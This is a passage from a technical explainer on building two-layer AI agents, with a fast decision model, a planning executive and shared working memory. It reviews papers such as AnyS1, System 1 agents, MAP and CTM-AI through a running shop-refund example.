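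Switching models in the middle of a task means reprocessing the conversation, because a prompt cache works for only one model. If a router moved the refund to another model at the ninth call, that model would have to process all 7,000 tokens from scratch. Changing the effort level can have the same effect. Anthropic warns that after such a change in Claude Code, its programming agent, most models reread the whole conversation without the cache on the next request. Several recent Claude models let a program change the effort for a single message without losing the cache.

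A shop with a few hundred refund requests a month should probably use one model with a well-cached prompt at low reasoning effort. This is cheap enough, and the shop has no second layer to maintain. Splitting the agent makes more sense if decisions must take only milliseconds, the volume is very large, customer data must stay on the shop's own small computer, or the agent must never put an invented value into a payment.

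### One-pass decision models

With routers and effort settings, a language model still generates text at each step. A one-pass decision model instead takes a description of the situation, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option after a single run through the network. Most recent ones are adapted language models. Some use the probability that each option's label (A, B, C) is the next token, while others have a new output stage that scores the options directly.

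These models are very cheap to run, but adding one can still make an agent more expensive. In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, Vats (2026) paid about $0.00008 per decision for Jev, a commercial model of this kind, and had it advise an agent working in a computer terminal on whether to continue, change approach, check its work or stop. Over 21 tasks, the agent passed 73.0% of its attempts with or without the advice, but the advice raised the cost by 19%. When the advice was instead drawn at random, with the same frequencies as Jev's earlier choices, the agent passed about as often and the cost did not rise.

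Jev's probabilities were informative but far too low. When the agent reported that it had finished, Jev gave an average probability of 0.50 that this was correct, but 87% of those runs passed. Jev therefore kept triggering checks on work that was already correct. Its own fees were only 0.11% of the spending, but it replaced none of the large model's work and added some.

### How AnyS1 divides a workflow

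AnyS1, a system from November 2026, uses a decision model to replace calls to the large model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Anywhere*, start from skills, whose written instructions usually say where a choice comes up and what the options are. AnyS1 turns the instructions into a program with three kinds of step, which for the refund agent might look like this:

| Step | Kind | What handles it |
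|---|---|---|
| Fetch the order, then compare the date and price with the limits | Fixed | Ordinary code |
| Decide whether the item is damaged, wrong or unwanted | Choice from a known list | Decision model, or the large model when confidence is low |
| Decide whether the message mentions an injury | Choice from a known list | The same |
| Work out a fair refund for half of a discounted bundle | Open-ended | Large model |
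| Answer an unusual complaint | Open-ended | Large model |

Earlier systems of this sort needed engineers to pick the choices by hand and train a decision model for one workflow. Li and colleagues wanted a single model that would work on workflows it had never seen, so they collected training examples from 1,072 public skills in four stages:

1. **Finding the choices.** A large language model read each skill three times and listed its decision points, with a supporting quotation for each that had to match the text exactly. Li and colleagues kept a choice only if at least two readings found it.
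2. **Creating tasks.** The language model wrote a realistic task for the skill, along with files, a solution and a checking program. A task survived only if the checker rejected the starting files and accepted the solution.
3. **Recording situations.** An agent carried out the 2,846 surviving tasks in isolated containers. For each choice it faced, another step copied the messages and tool outputs that the agent had seen just beforehand.
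4. **Labelling.** A language model answered each choice twice, the second time with the options in reverse order. Li and colleagues kept the example if both answers agreed, as 89.2% did.

This produced 17,865 decision points and 25,986 labelled examples. Of the decision points, 64.5% were choices from a list, 21.3% were fixed and 14.2% were open-ended. Most of the choices required some inference from the text, so a simple lookup could not have replaced the model.

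When tested on situations from real runs, a model trained on recorded situations got 83.8% of choices right, while one trained on situations made up by a language model got 65.0%. Li and colleagues think the made-up situations were too tidy compared with the terse, cut-off output of real tools.

### Training the decision model and setting its threshold

The decision model is Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, plus a small output stage that compares the options with one another and scores each. Li and colleagues trained it with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct option slightly below the usual 1. With four options, the target is 0.925 for the correct option and 0.025 for each of the others.

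Smoothing barely changed how often the model was right, but it made the probabilities more useful. Without smoothing, the probabilities clustered near 1 even in unfamiliar situations, and the threshold for trusting an answer had to rise to 0.998. Of the choices above the threshold, 92.4% matched the reference answers, compared with 97.7% with smoothing.

When the program reaches a choice, it uses the decision model's answer if that answer's top probability reaches the threshold. Otherwise the large model chooses. The threshold is the lowest value above which at least 95% of the answers match a set of reference answers. Suppose 120 recorded choices score above 0.90 and 111 of them match. That is 92.5%, so 0.90 is too low. If 100 score above 0.95 and 96 match, 0.95 is high enough.

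AnyS1 can get the reference answers from trial runs, in which the large model makes every choice in 50 practice tasks while the decision model scores the same choices in the background. No person labels the choices, so the threshold is based on agreement with the large model, and the fast layer can repeat that model's mistakes. Twenty practice tasks gave nearly the same result as 50, but with five, the share of choices kept by the fast layer on one benchmark varied from 19% to 75%. Without trial runs, AnyS1 uses a general threshold of 0.918, which comes from 153 examples in other skills.

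In one logged run, the task was to buy a navy fleece-lined women's winter coat for under $90. The large model took over any choice for which the decision model's top probability was below 0.948, a threshold set from trial runs. The large model wrote the search query and code ran it. The decision model then gave a probability of 0.955 that the results included the right kind of product. When it had to pick which of nine products to open, its top option had a probability of only 0.358, so the large model chose. Code checked the price, but the coat did not come in navy, so the program went back to the results. The large model then chose a coat that came in navy and was priced at $36.99.

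### What compiling saved and what the decision model added

Li and colleagues tested AnyS1 on three benchmarks that were not in its training data. SOPBench has 268 customer-service tasks with strict procedures, ALFWorld has 134 household tasks, and WebShop has 500 shopping tasks in a catalogue of 1.18 million products. They ran every test with two large models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Sol. The baseline was an agent in which the large model read the skills and decided every step itself.

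With trial runs, AnyS1 cut the cost per task by 75–91% and the time spent waiting for models by 63–92%. An intermediate version, which ran the same compiled program but in which the large model made every choice, shows where the savings came from. The table gives task success in percent (for WebShop, a score out of 100), with the cost saving in brackets.

| Set-up | SOPBench | ALFWorld | WebShop | Average saving |
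|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek reads the skills | 55.2 | 82.8 | 54.9 | – |
| DeepSeek, compiled, takes every choice | 83.2 (86%) | 96.3 (81%) | 66.9 (76%) | 81% |
| DeepSeek with AnyS1, trial runs | 84.3 (91%) | 95.5 (88%) | 68.1 (86%) | 89% |
| DeepSeek with AnyS1, no trial runs | 83.2 (87%) | 95.5 (85%) | 67.9 (89%) | 87% |
| GPT-6 Sol reads the skills | 61.2 | 88.8 | 48.5 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol, compiled, takes every choice | 82.1 (86%) | 96.3 (56%) | 70.6 (72%) | 71% |
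| GPT-6 Sol with AnyS1, trial runs | 82.5 (91%) | 95.5 (75%) | 70.4 (80%) | 82% |
| GPT-6 Sol with AnyS1, no trial runs | 82.5 (88%) | 94.0 (69%) | 70.1 (86%) | 81% |

Most of the saving, and nearly all of the improvement in task success, came from compiling. A compiled program cannot skip a step, and it does not resend a growing history to the large model. Adding the decision model raised the average saving from 81% to 89% with DeepSeek and from 71% to 82% with GPT-6 Sol. This removed roughly 30–40% of the cost that remained after compiling, and 38–48% of the remaining model time. The decision model made each choice in 22 to 32 milliseconds, while DeepSeek took more than 1.5 seconds.

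Part of the gain attributed to compiling comes from adjusting the reasoning effort. In the compiled versions, Li and colleagues turned the large model's reasoning off for choices from a list and left it on for open-ended steps, while the agent that read the skills reasoned throughout. A designer who has already cached the prompt and lowered the effort should expect a smaller gain from compiling than the one in the table.

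The programs also came from unusually orderly material. SOPBench supplies its procedures in a form that a computer can read directly, and the other two benchmarks needed only 13 programs between them. Li and colleagues leave the automatic compiling of ordinary public skills to future work. (How an agent can compile procedures from its own past runs is a separate matter, taken up later.)

The threshold mattered most on ALFWorld, where an early mistake in a search affects every later step. When the decision model made every choice regardless of confidence, success fell to 40.3% on ALFWorld but did not change on SOPBench. With the threshold, the fast layer's answers on the test tasks matched the large model's 92.7% of the time on SOPBench, 92.4% on ALFWorld and 84.3% on WebShop, all below the 95% target. The general threshold fitted the individual benchmarks even less well. It let the fast layer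 make only 40% of the choices on SOPBench, where the layer could safely have made nearly all of them, and 55% on WebShop, where one in five of the layer's choices differed from the large model's.

### The cost equation

Li and colleagues split the cost of a two-layer agent into three parts, which gives a quick way to estimate a saving before building anything. Let $C_0$ be the cost of the compiled workflow when the large model takes every choice, and let $s$ be the share of that cost spent on choices. If the fast layer keeps a fraction $k$ of the choices, measured by cost, and running it adds an overhead of $\kappa$, the new cost $C$ is

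$$\frac{C}{C_0} = (1 - s) + s(1 - k) + \kappa$$

The first term is the open-ended work, the second is the choices that still go to the large model, and the third is the fast layer itself. The saving is therefore $sk - \kappa$.

Suppose choices make up 60% of the refund agent's cost, the fast layer handles 80% of them, and the overhead is 1%. The new cost is 0.40 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.53 of the old one, a saving of 47%. Even a perfect decision model that handled every choice could save only 59%, because the open-ended work and the overhead would remain.

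The equation agrees roughly with the DeepSeek results. Choices took up about 29% of the compiled cost on SOPBench and about 90% on ALFWorld and WebShop. The fast layer kept 98% of the choices on SOPBench, 50% on ALFWorld and 41% on WebShop. Ignoring overhead, that predicts savings of 28%, 45% and 38%, respectively. The measured savings, from the rounded figures in the table, were 36%, 37% and 42%. The match is loose because some choices cost more than others and a different choice can lengthen or shorten the rest of a task.

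SOPBench also illustrates how easy it is to get $s$ wrong by counting steps. Even when most steps in a workflow are choices, a few open-ended steps can account for most of the cost, so $s$ has to be calculated from the bill.

The equation leaves out the cost of mistakes, which could matter more to a shop. If the agent costs 1p per request, close to Martin's figure, and handles 10,000 requests a month, a 47% saving comes to £47. Two extra wrong refunds on £35 kettles would cost £70, more than the saving.

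### Agents that generate no text at all

AnyS1 keeps a large model for open-ended steps, but in *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) build agents for medical and biological research that don't use a model to generate text. They mainly worry that a language model may fill in a setting the user never gave, and that every later step of an analysis then depends on it.

A System 1 agent begins with a multiple-choice question that lists every available tool plus "none of these". If the two most likely tools are within 0.3 of each other in probability, the agent uses a second question to determine which of them has settings for the values in the request. It then uses a yes/no question to check whether the chosen tool can do the job, and declines if the probability of "yes" is below 0.5.

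Ordinary code turns the tool's settings into further questions. For a refund tool with an amount and a reason, the code would offer every number in the customer's message as a possible amount, along with "not specified". It would offer the shop's list of reasons in the same way. If a required value is missing, the agent asks the user for it with a prewritten question.

Tzanis and Klontzas tried six decision models with 157 tools and compared them with nine language models, each with reasoning on and off. All ran on a single graphics card. On 1,952 requests, the best System 1 agent chose the right tool, or correctly declined, 97.0% of the time, against 95.2% for the best language-model agent. It got the whole request right 93.9% of the time, against 91.3%. The two approaches' best scores for filling in the values that users had stated were nearly equal, at 97.0% and 97.2%.

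The clearer difference was in invented values. The 10,888 calls by System 1 agents contained none, because the decision model can only pick from what the code offers, while between 5.5% and 19.7% of the language models' calls contained at least one.

On 174 further requests that lacked a required value, the System 1 agents did the right thing 86.2–93.7% of the time and the language models at most 5.7%. The scoring was harsh on the language models because they got credit only for calling the right tool with the missing value left blank, so one that asked the user for the value counted as wrong. They also had no instructions for such cases, and the test did not include the much larger models that run in the cloud.

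An agent of this kind can also be slow. It sends the decision model about 12 questions per request, and the most accurate version took 10.1 seconds, more than twice as long as the most accurate language-model agent. A slightly less accurate version, which got 92.9% of requests fully right, took 2.6 seconds and used about half as much energy as that language-model agent.

### What a list of options cannot express

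A fast layer that picks from a list can only produce what is on the list. Tzanis and Klontzas looked for missing options by temporarily replacing the decision model with a program that always picked the right option when there was one. Any request that still failed needed a value that the code had not offered. They fixed many of these failures with general rules, such as rules for converting units and reading numbers written as words.

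Rules of that kind cannot decide how much to offer a customer who asks for "something off" a scratched kettle. The right answer may be £12, which appears in neither the message nor the policy. Someone could add fixed discounts of 10%, 25% and 50% to the list, but the fast layer still could not weigh the scratch against the price to set its own figure. It also cannot write an apology, plan steps that nobody has foreseen, or notice that the question is the wrong one.

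The "None of these" option helps only if the model chooses it. The System 1 agents declined almost every request for which there was no tool. When a tool did the right job but could not accept the user's kind of input, they declined only 57.3% of requests on average, and the language models did worse. In the shop, the comparable case is a refund request for a kettle bought from a different seller. The wording fits the refund tool, and only the order record would show that the tool does not apply.

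A fast layer can go beyond its list by generating output, but it then loses the guarantee against invented values. *LuthorSQL* (2026) describes a one-pass model that turns questions into database queries. The model alone was right 58.9% of the time, but its confidence was a fairly good guide to when it was right. It answered the 45.4% of questions it was most confident about and passed the rest to a slower agent. Together they scored 78.4%, half a percentage point less than the agent alone.

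## Building the executive

The executive handles any request that the fast layer's options do not cover. Suppose a customer bought a kettle and a toaster as a bundle for £60, though they cost £35 and £40 separately. The kettle arrived cracked, and the customer wants to keep the toaster. The executive has to set subgoals, propose actions, notice conflicts with the rules, predict results, judge the states that would follow, and decide when a subgoal is finished. A single language model can do all of this in one stream of text. The Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) instead gives each job to a language model with its own prompt.

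| Job | In the bundle refund | MAP module |
|---|---|---|
| Set subgoals | Find the kettle's share of the £60, then settle the claim | TaskDecomposer |
| Propose actions | Refund £35, refund a proportional £28, or send a new kettle | Actor |
| Notice conflict | Reject £35, because the policy caps a refund at what the customer paid for the item | Monitor |
| Predict results | After a £28 refund, the customer has paid £32 for the toaster | Predictor |
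| Judge states | A refund leaves only a reply to write, while a new kettle leaves a parcel to send and a delivery to track | Evaluator |
| Decide when a subgoal is finished | The payment service has confirmed the £28, as well as receiving the request | Orchestrator |

### The Modular Agentic Planner

When language models planned a route through a building described in text, they often went through doors that did not exist. But they could recognise the same moves as invalid when asked about them separately. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) concluded that the models had the component skills but could not reliably coordinate them, and introduced MAP to coordinate them. *Nature Communications* published the work in 2025 as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*.

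The inspiration was the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that people depend on for planning. Mondal and colleagues compare the Monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex, which has a role in detecting conflict. They compare the Predictor and Evaluator to the orbitofrontal cortex, and the TaskDecomposer and Orchestrator to the anterior prefrontal cortex. MAP plans as follows:

1. The TaskDecomposer turns the starting state and the goal into subgoals (only one per problem in the experiments).
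2. The Actor proposes two actions towards the current subgoal.
3. The Monitor checks them against the rules. If an action is invalid, the Monitor explains why and the Actor tries again, for up to ten rounds.
4. The Predictor works out the state that each action would produce. MAP then repeats steps 2 to 4 from each of those states, so that it looks two moves ahead.
5. The Evaluator estimates how many moves would remain at the end of each branch. MAP adds the first action of the best branch to its plan and treats the predicted state as the current one.
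6. The Orchestrator checks whether that state meets the subgoal. If it does, MAP moves on to the next subgoal or the final goal, and otherwise it returns to step 2.

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, three disks of different sizes sit on peg A. The player has to move them to peg C one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A good subgoal is to get the two smaller disks onto peg B. If the player moves the smallest disk to C and the middle one to B, the subgoal is one move away. If the smallest disk goes to B first, it is already on the right peg, but the middle disk then has to go to C, which leaves the subgoal three moves away. Looking two moves ahead is enough to find the better first move, provided the Evaluator estimates these distances correctly.

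MAP produces its whole plan before it acts, so it never compares its predictions with what happened. That is fine for a puzzle, but a refund executive also has to handle failed payments.

### What the modules added and what they cost

Mondal and colleagues ran MAP on 2023 and early 2024 versions of GPT-4. They compared it with GPT-4 alone and with four other methods: worked examples, worked examples with written reasoning, debate between several copies of GPT-4, and tree-of-thought, which also searches ahead but has fewer specialised modules. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The last two tasks come from the PlanBench benchmark. Logistics involves moving goods by truck and plane, and Mystery Blocksworld is a block-stacking puzzle with arbitrary names for the blocks and moves.

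| Task | GPT-4 alone | Best other method | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, three disks | 11 | 46 | 74 |
| Tower of Hanoi, four disks | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| Four-step route | 20 | 50 | 95 |
| Route after a door is locked | 54 | 69 | 85 |
| Route after rewards change | 31 | 54 | 48 |
| Logistics | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.2 | 10.6 | 27.4 |

The task with changed rewards resembles the devaluation test for habits, because the planner first solves a problem and then learns that the rewards have new values. It was the only task in the table on which MAP did not come first, though MAP fell short by less than one problem out of 13. On StrategyQA, which asks questions such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop, MAP scored 87.7%, the best other method 84.7%, and people 87%.

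To find out which modules mattered, Mondal and colleagues removed them one at a time on the three-disk puzzle. MAP's score fell from 74% to 50% without the TaskDecomposer, to 32% without the search, and to 27% without the Monitor. Without the Monitor, 31% of moves broke the rules, compared with none in the full version. This was the only puzzle on which all six modules ran. On PlanBench, for example, the search required too much computation to use.

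Some modules were also less reliable than others. In one run, MAP failed on six of 24 three-disk problems. The Actor and the Evaluator made mistakes in all six and the TaskDecomposer in two, while the Monitor, Predictor and Orchestrator made none.

MAP needed 149 calls and about 124,000 tokens per three-disk problem, compared with one call and about 1,000 tokens for GPT-4 with worked examples. A version of MAP that saved and reused module outputs cut this to 42 calls and 50,000 tokens, with no loss of accuracy. With a smaller model, Llama3-70B, MAP solved 50% of the problems, compared with 29% for the best other method using the same model.

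### Planning by later models

Unlike GPT-4, newer models reason at length before answering, and some now beat MAP's scores without any modules. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu et al., 2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash alone solved about 97% of problems in both Logistics and Mystery Blocksworld. The problem samples differed from MAP's, and a language model graded the solutions, but neither is likely to explain a gap of about 70 percentage points.

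La Malfa and colleagues also built a different kind of executive, in which language-model agents translate a problem into a formal planning language and a conventional planning program searches for the solution. This made almost no difference to Gemini-3-flash on PlanBench, but it raised GPT-5.4 from 49% to 100% on Logistics and from 33% to 100% on Mystery Blocksworld. Size probably doesn't explain the low scores GPT-5.4 got on its own, since the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% across four PlanBench tasks, compared with 28% for GPT-5.4. But the system lowered Gemini-2.5-flash's score from 78% to 20% on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

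MAP's results therefore show that separate modules helped GPT-4 and Llama3-70B, but they are weak evidence that a current reasoning model needs them. A designer should first measure how well the model plans without them. The Monitor has the strongest case for staying separate, because it mattered most in the tests and ordinary code can often do its job, such as rejecting any refund above what the customer paid.

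### The argument for an engineered executive

In *Beyond Scaling*, Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that larger models will still need an executive layer. They say the ability to act towards goals "cannot spontaneously emerge from more pre-training compute" (pre-training is a model's initial training on huge amounts of text), and that engineers therefore have to build it into the program around the model. They compare today's large models to patients with prefrontal damage, who speak fluently and keep their general knowledge but fail at planning and carrying out a series of steps. Norman and Shallice drew on similar patients for their supervisory system. Tian and colleagues also call for an "artificial ACC", named after the anterior cingulate cortex, to check for conflicts and errors much as MAP's Monitor does.

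*Beyond Scaling* is a position paper without experiments. Tian and colleagues say that its brain analogy concerns function, not anatomy. Their larger aim is to move personal agents onto phones and laptops, where models are smaller and less able to recover from their own mistakes.

The analogy suits GPT-4, which could often recognise an invalid move but made such moves anyway, but it suits later models less well. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested single models on 360 new planning tasks, with no tools and no outer executive, and checked every plan with a validation program. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner solved 234. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when every meaningful name was replaced with a random string. Some of the valid plans had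 more than 200 steps. The models used far more computing power than the conventional planners, which run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds.

These results don't quite refute Tian and colleagues' claim about pre-training, because Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's leap probably came from specific training on reasoning problems. But the results do undermine the conclusion that planning has to come from a program outside the model.

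Models seem to plan much less when they cannot write out their reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for plans inside Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some models represented an upcoming word, such as "accountant", early enough to write "an" before it instead of "a". This ability grew with model size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) adds that signs of a plan inside a model do not guarantee that the plan affects its output.

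The case for outside help is stronger with small models, though a simple executive may not provide it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 planning questions to 11 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Two separate abilities explained the results better than one. The first is judging whether an action is allowed and what state it leads to. The second is judging whether a state can ever be reached and which facts every successful plan must pass through. In their statistical model, the probability of a correct answer is

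$$P = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the model's two abilities, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are how much the question demands of each, and $\sigma$ turns each difference into a probability. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on the first part and 20% on the second answers correctly only 18% of the time.

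Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second. Huang and colleagues also tried a simple outer executive, in which the model kept files of states to explore, states visited and dead ends. For seven of the eight models that could use it, this was no more accurate than ordinary written reasoning. The pattern fits MAP's failures, in which the Monitor and Predictor made no mistakes. Both modules depend on the first ability. A small model might therefore correctly judge that the policy allows a £28 refund, but fail to foresee that paying it will close the order and block any later claim on the toaster.

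### Whether agents follow their own plans

A model that can write a good plan may still not follow it. In September 2026, Oota, Herrera and colleagues, in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested this with three models on household tasks (ALFWorld), software repair (SWE-bench Verified) and two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena). They compared three set-ups:

- The agent acts one step at a time without declaring a plan.
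- The agent declares a plan, which goes into its prompt, and then acts through the same step-by-step loop.
- The agent chooses one of four kinds of plan, and a program built for that kind controls the execution. The plan can be fixed in advance, revised after each step, divided into subgoals, or one of several candidates that the program tries before picking the best attempt.

For the second set-up, a rule-based checker matched the declared steps to the agent's actions. A run counted as following the plan only if every step the checker could score appeared in the declared order, though other actions could come in between. On three of the benchmarks, only 12–45% of runs passed, depending on the model, compared with 42–68% on WebArena. Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5–21% of those with six or seven.

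These percentages are rough. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the checker's agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, and the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35. The checker also counts a change of plan as a failure even when the facts have changed and the executive should change its plan.

Putting the plan in the prompt improved task success only a little, while building it into the control program often improved it a lot. The table gives the success rates of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in percent.

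| Set-up | ALFWorld | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| No declared plan | 44 | 38 |
| Plan in the prompt | 48 | 36 |
| Program for subgoals | 84 | 44 |
| Program that tries several plans | 92 | 40 |
| Program for the kind of plan the model chose | 72 | 42 |

Part of the 92% comes from having several attempts. But when Oota and colleagues gave plain step-by-step agents three attempts and the same way of picking the best, those agents still trailed by 12–38 percentage points on ALFWorld, depending on the model. The models were also poor at choosing which kind of plan to use, and their choices did no better than the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks.

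The quality of a written plan was a poor predictor of success. Another language model scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3. In the second set-up, DeepSeek's plans averaged 2.84, but it completed fewer than half the tasks. In every set-up that Oota and colleagues scored, the correlation between plan score and task success was at most 0.18.

Testers therefore need to check an executive's actions as well as its plan. For the bundle refund, the executive might plan to look up the order, check for an earlier claim on it, work out the kettle's share, pay and reply. If it then skips the claim check, the plan still reads well and £28 is still the right share, so testers can find the omission only in the record of its actions. They can search that record for the steps that must never be missed, and allow the executive to change the others. The shop can also enforce such a step in code by blocking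 the payment tool until working memory contains the result of the claim check.

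## Designing the shared working memory

Blocking a payment until working memory contains a claim check protects the shop only if that entry is correct and up to date. A designer therefore has to decide what the shared store holds, in what format, who may write each field, how much fits, when an entry expires, and what happens when both layers write at once. For the refund agent, part of the answer might look like this (the values are illustrative):

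| Field | Example | Who may write it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | Delivered, not refunded (version 7) | Code that reads the order database | When the database has a newer version |
| Complaint | Cracked lid | Classifier, or executive after a hand-off | When the customer corrects it |
| Claim check | No earlier claim | Claim-checking tool | After one payment attempt |
| Plan | Refund £35, then reply | Executive | When the executive replaces it |
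| Payment | Confirmation number | Payment tool | When the case closes |

### What to store and in what format

An agent needs a record of what its actions did as well as the facts of the case. *BrainMem* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent that had to wash a sponge but kept turning the tap on and off because it had lost track of what it was holding, which was still the sponge. After every action, BrainMem's working memory stores the action, whether it worked, what the agent is holding, where the agent is, and the time. Together, this memory and two longer-term ones raised GPT-4o's success rate on a set of simulated household tasks from 56.3% to 75.0%.

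An entry's format determines whether ordinary code can check it. Suppose an agent must choose San Francisco if the temperature there is above 77°F, otherwise Miami if the temperature there is above 82°F, and otherwise New York. San Francisco is at 74°F and Miami is at 84°F, so the answer is Miami. *Structured Cognition for Behavioral Intelligence in Large Language Model Agents* (Kim, 2025) explains how an agent that keeps everything in its growing prompt can look up Miami's temperature twice, lose the reading, and confidently choose New York.

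Kim's alternative, the Structured Cognitive Loop, keeps the memory outside the language model. Each entry has a type, a time and an address, such as the temperature field of the Miami observation. The model can only propose an action, and must cite the entries that justify it. A small controller checks those entries, rejects repeated calls and decides when the task is finished. If the controller approves, a tool carries out the action and the result goes into memory. In the shop, the executive would propose a £35 refund and cite the delivery date and the 30-day limit, which the controller would compare.

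In a preliminary test, Kim compared this loop with four agents that kept their state in the prompt, all using the same model and tools. Each agent ran 360 episodes of three kinds of task: choosing a travel destination by temperature, sending an email only if the recipient was in the contacts, and generating an image only if a condition held. The loop succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 70.5–76.8% for the others, and made about half as many redundant calls. On the travel task, it succeeded 80.1% of the time without the external memory and 78.6% without the controller, and removing both brought its success rate close to that of the other agents. But the other agents were simple, and these short tasks test what the loop was built to do. An agent that already keeps structured notes would probably gain less.

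### Blackboards, global workspaces and typed records

Kim's memory is a typed record whose named fields hold the current values. Designers can also give each field an owner, as in the refund table. Two older plans have quite different rules for who may write to memory.

| | Blackboard | Global workspace | Typed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Any specialist program | Whichever content wins a competition | The owner of each field |
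| How much fits | Many partial results, including rivals | One item or a few | One current value per field |
| How others find out | A monitor starts the programs that a change concerns | Everyone receives the winner | Each layer reads the fields it needs |
| Possible use in the refund agent | Interpreting an unclear complaint | Interrupting all work when a message mentions an injury | Amounts, dates, statuses and approvals |

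The best-known early blackboard belonged to Hearsay-II, a 1970s program that answered spoken questions about computer science papers. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) traces how it processed the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" One specialist program divided the sound into segments and posted them on the blackboard. The segments triggered a second program, which posted likely syllables. The syllables triggered a third, which searched a vocabulary of 1,011 words for matches and typically found about 50 candidates per syllable. Rival words could stay on the blackboard together, each with its position in time and a credibility rating. A scheduler estimated how useful each waiting action would be and ran the most promising one, and no specialist called another directly. Hearsay-II interpreted 90% of its test sentences correctly.

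Any specialist program in Hearsay-II could change any entry. This works well for uncertain evidence, which a later program may have good reason to reinterpret, but it is dangerous for an approved refund. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a language-model version in which one agent finds contradictions on the blackboard and another maintains the quality of the messages. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey, warns that blackboards also need access permissions and protection against malicious input. For example, a customer's message might include the words "refund already approved by the manager", and no program should be able to copy them into the approval field. Giving every field permissions of this kind turns the blackboard into a typed record.

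The global workspace comes from a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988. Baars compared the mind to a theatre in which, as Shang (2026) explains in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, working memory is the stage, attention is a spotlight, and the audience consists of specialists working unconsciously in parallel. The whole audience receives whatever is in the spotlight. Any specialist that finds it relevant can respond, and its response then competes for the spotlight. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) explains that an item stays in the workspace only if enough specialists respond positively. The cognitive architecture LIDA implements the theory as a program. Its workspace contains small competing processes called attention codelets, according to *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026). Designers can use this mechanism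 without taking a position on consciousness.

A workspace admits very little at once, so the whole system attends to the same thing. This difference from a blackboard is more important than the one Shang emphasizes, which is that agents have to keep checking a blackboard for changes, whereas a broadcast prompts them to act. Shang's distinction holds for a plain shared file but not for Hearsay-II, a blackboard system whose monitor started the relevant programs whenever an entry changed. Shang proposes a language-model agent with a workspace but reports no experiments with it.

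### A language-model agent with a global workspace

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CTM-AI*, built and tested an agent with a global workspace and no executive. Its specialists are language models, each with its own tool or type of input. In each round, every specialist writes a short finding, some questions for the others, and three scores for its own finding. These combine into

$$s = s_{\text{relevance}} + s_{\text{confidence}} + 0.2\,s_{\text{surprise}}$$

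In the shop, an order specialist might report that the kettle arrived 12 days ago, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for a total of 1.72. A photo specialist might report that the picture shows a different kettle, with scores of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, for a total of 1.76. The agent picks one finding at random, with better odds for higher totals, and puts it in a memory that holds only one. If the finding's total passes a threshold, it becomes the answer. Otherwise, every specialist receives the finding and adds it to its notes. The winning specialist also forms direct links with other high scorers so they can question one another, and a new round begins.

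Yu and colleagues compared methods using the same small model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, on tool-use tasks (StableToolBench) and web tasks (WebArena-Lite). The table gives success rates in percent, with the average number of model calls in brackets.

| Method | Tool use | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 32.9 (5.2) | 12.1 (7.7) |
| Several agents with a central orchestrator | 56.5 (14.7) | 16.4 (38.4) |
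| Best other multi-agent method | 58.3 (19.4) | 20.7 (28.6) |
| CTM-AI | 62.9 (12.5) | 25.1 (38.2) |

CTM-AI beat the orchestrator, the method most like an executive, though a small model may be a poor orchestrator. CTM-AI also made two to five times as many model calls as a single agent. Adding specialists gave diminishing returns. Going from one specialist to 32 raised the average pass rate on tool use from 41.8% to 62.3%, but it also raised the number of calls from 5.6 to 108.

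The broadcast was the least important of the four mechanisms that Yu and colleagues removed in a test of detecting sarcasm in video clips. The score fell by 6.7 points without the repeated rounds, 5.6 without the competition, 3.9 without the direct links and 3.5 without the broadcast. The full system scored only half a point more than the same model working alone (72.2 against 71.7) and needed nearly ten times as many calls. The evidence for this design therefore comes mostly from the tool and web tasks.

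### Checking that a layer uses what it reads

A layer can receive shared information and ignore it. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, developed a test for this using small networks in which one module knows who holds each object and another knows where each person is. Asked where the football is, the network needs both. In one input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second input, Bill has it and is in the kitchen. He and Wu ran the first input but replaced the first module's message with its message from the second. The answer shows what the receiving module does:

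- "Room" means that it ignores the message.
- "Kitchen" means that the message already contained a finished answer, which the module passed on.
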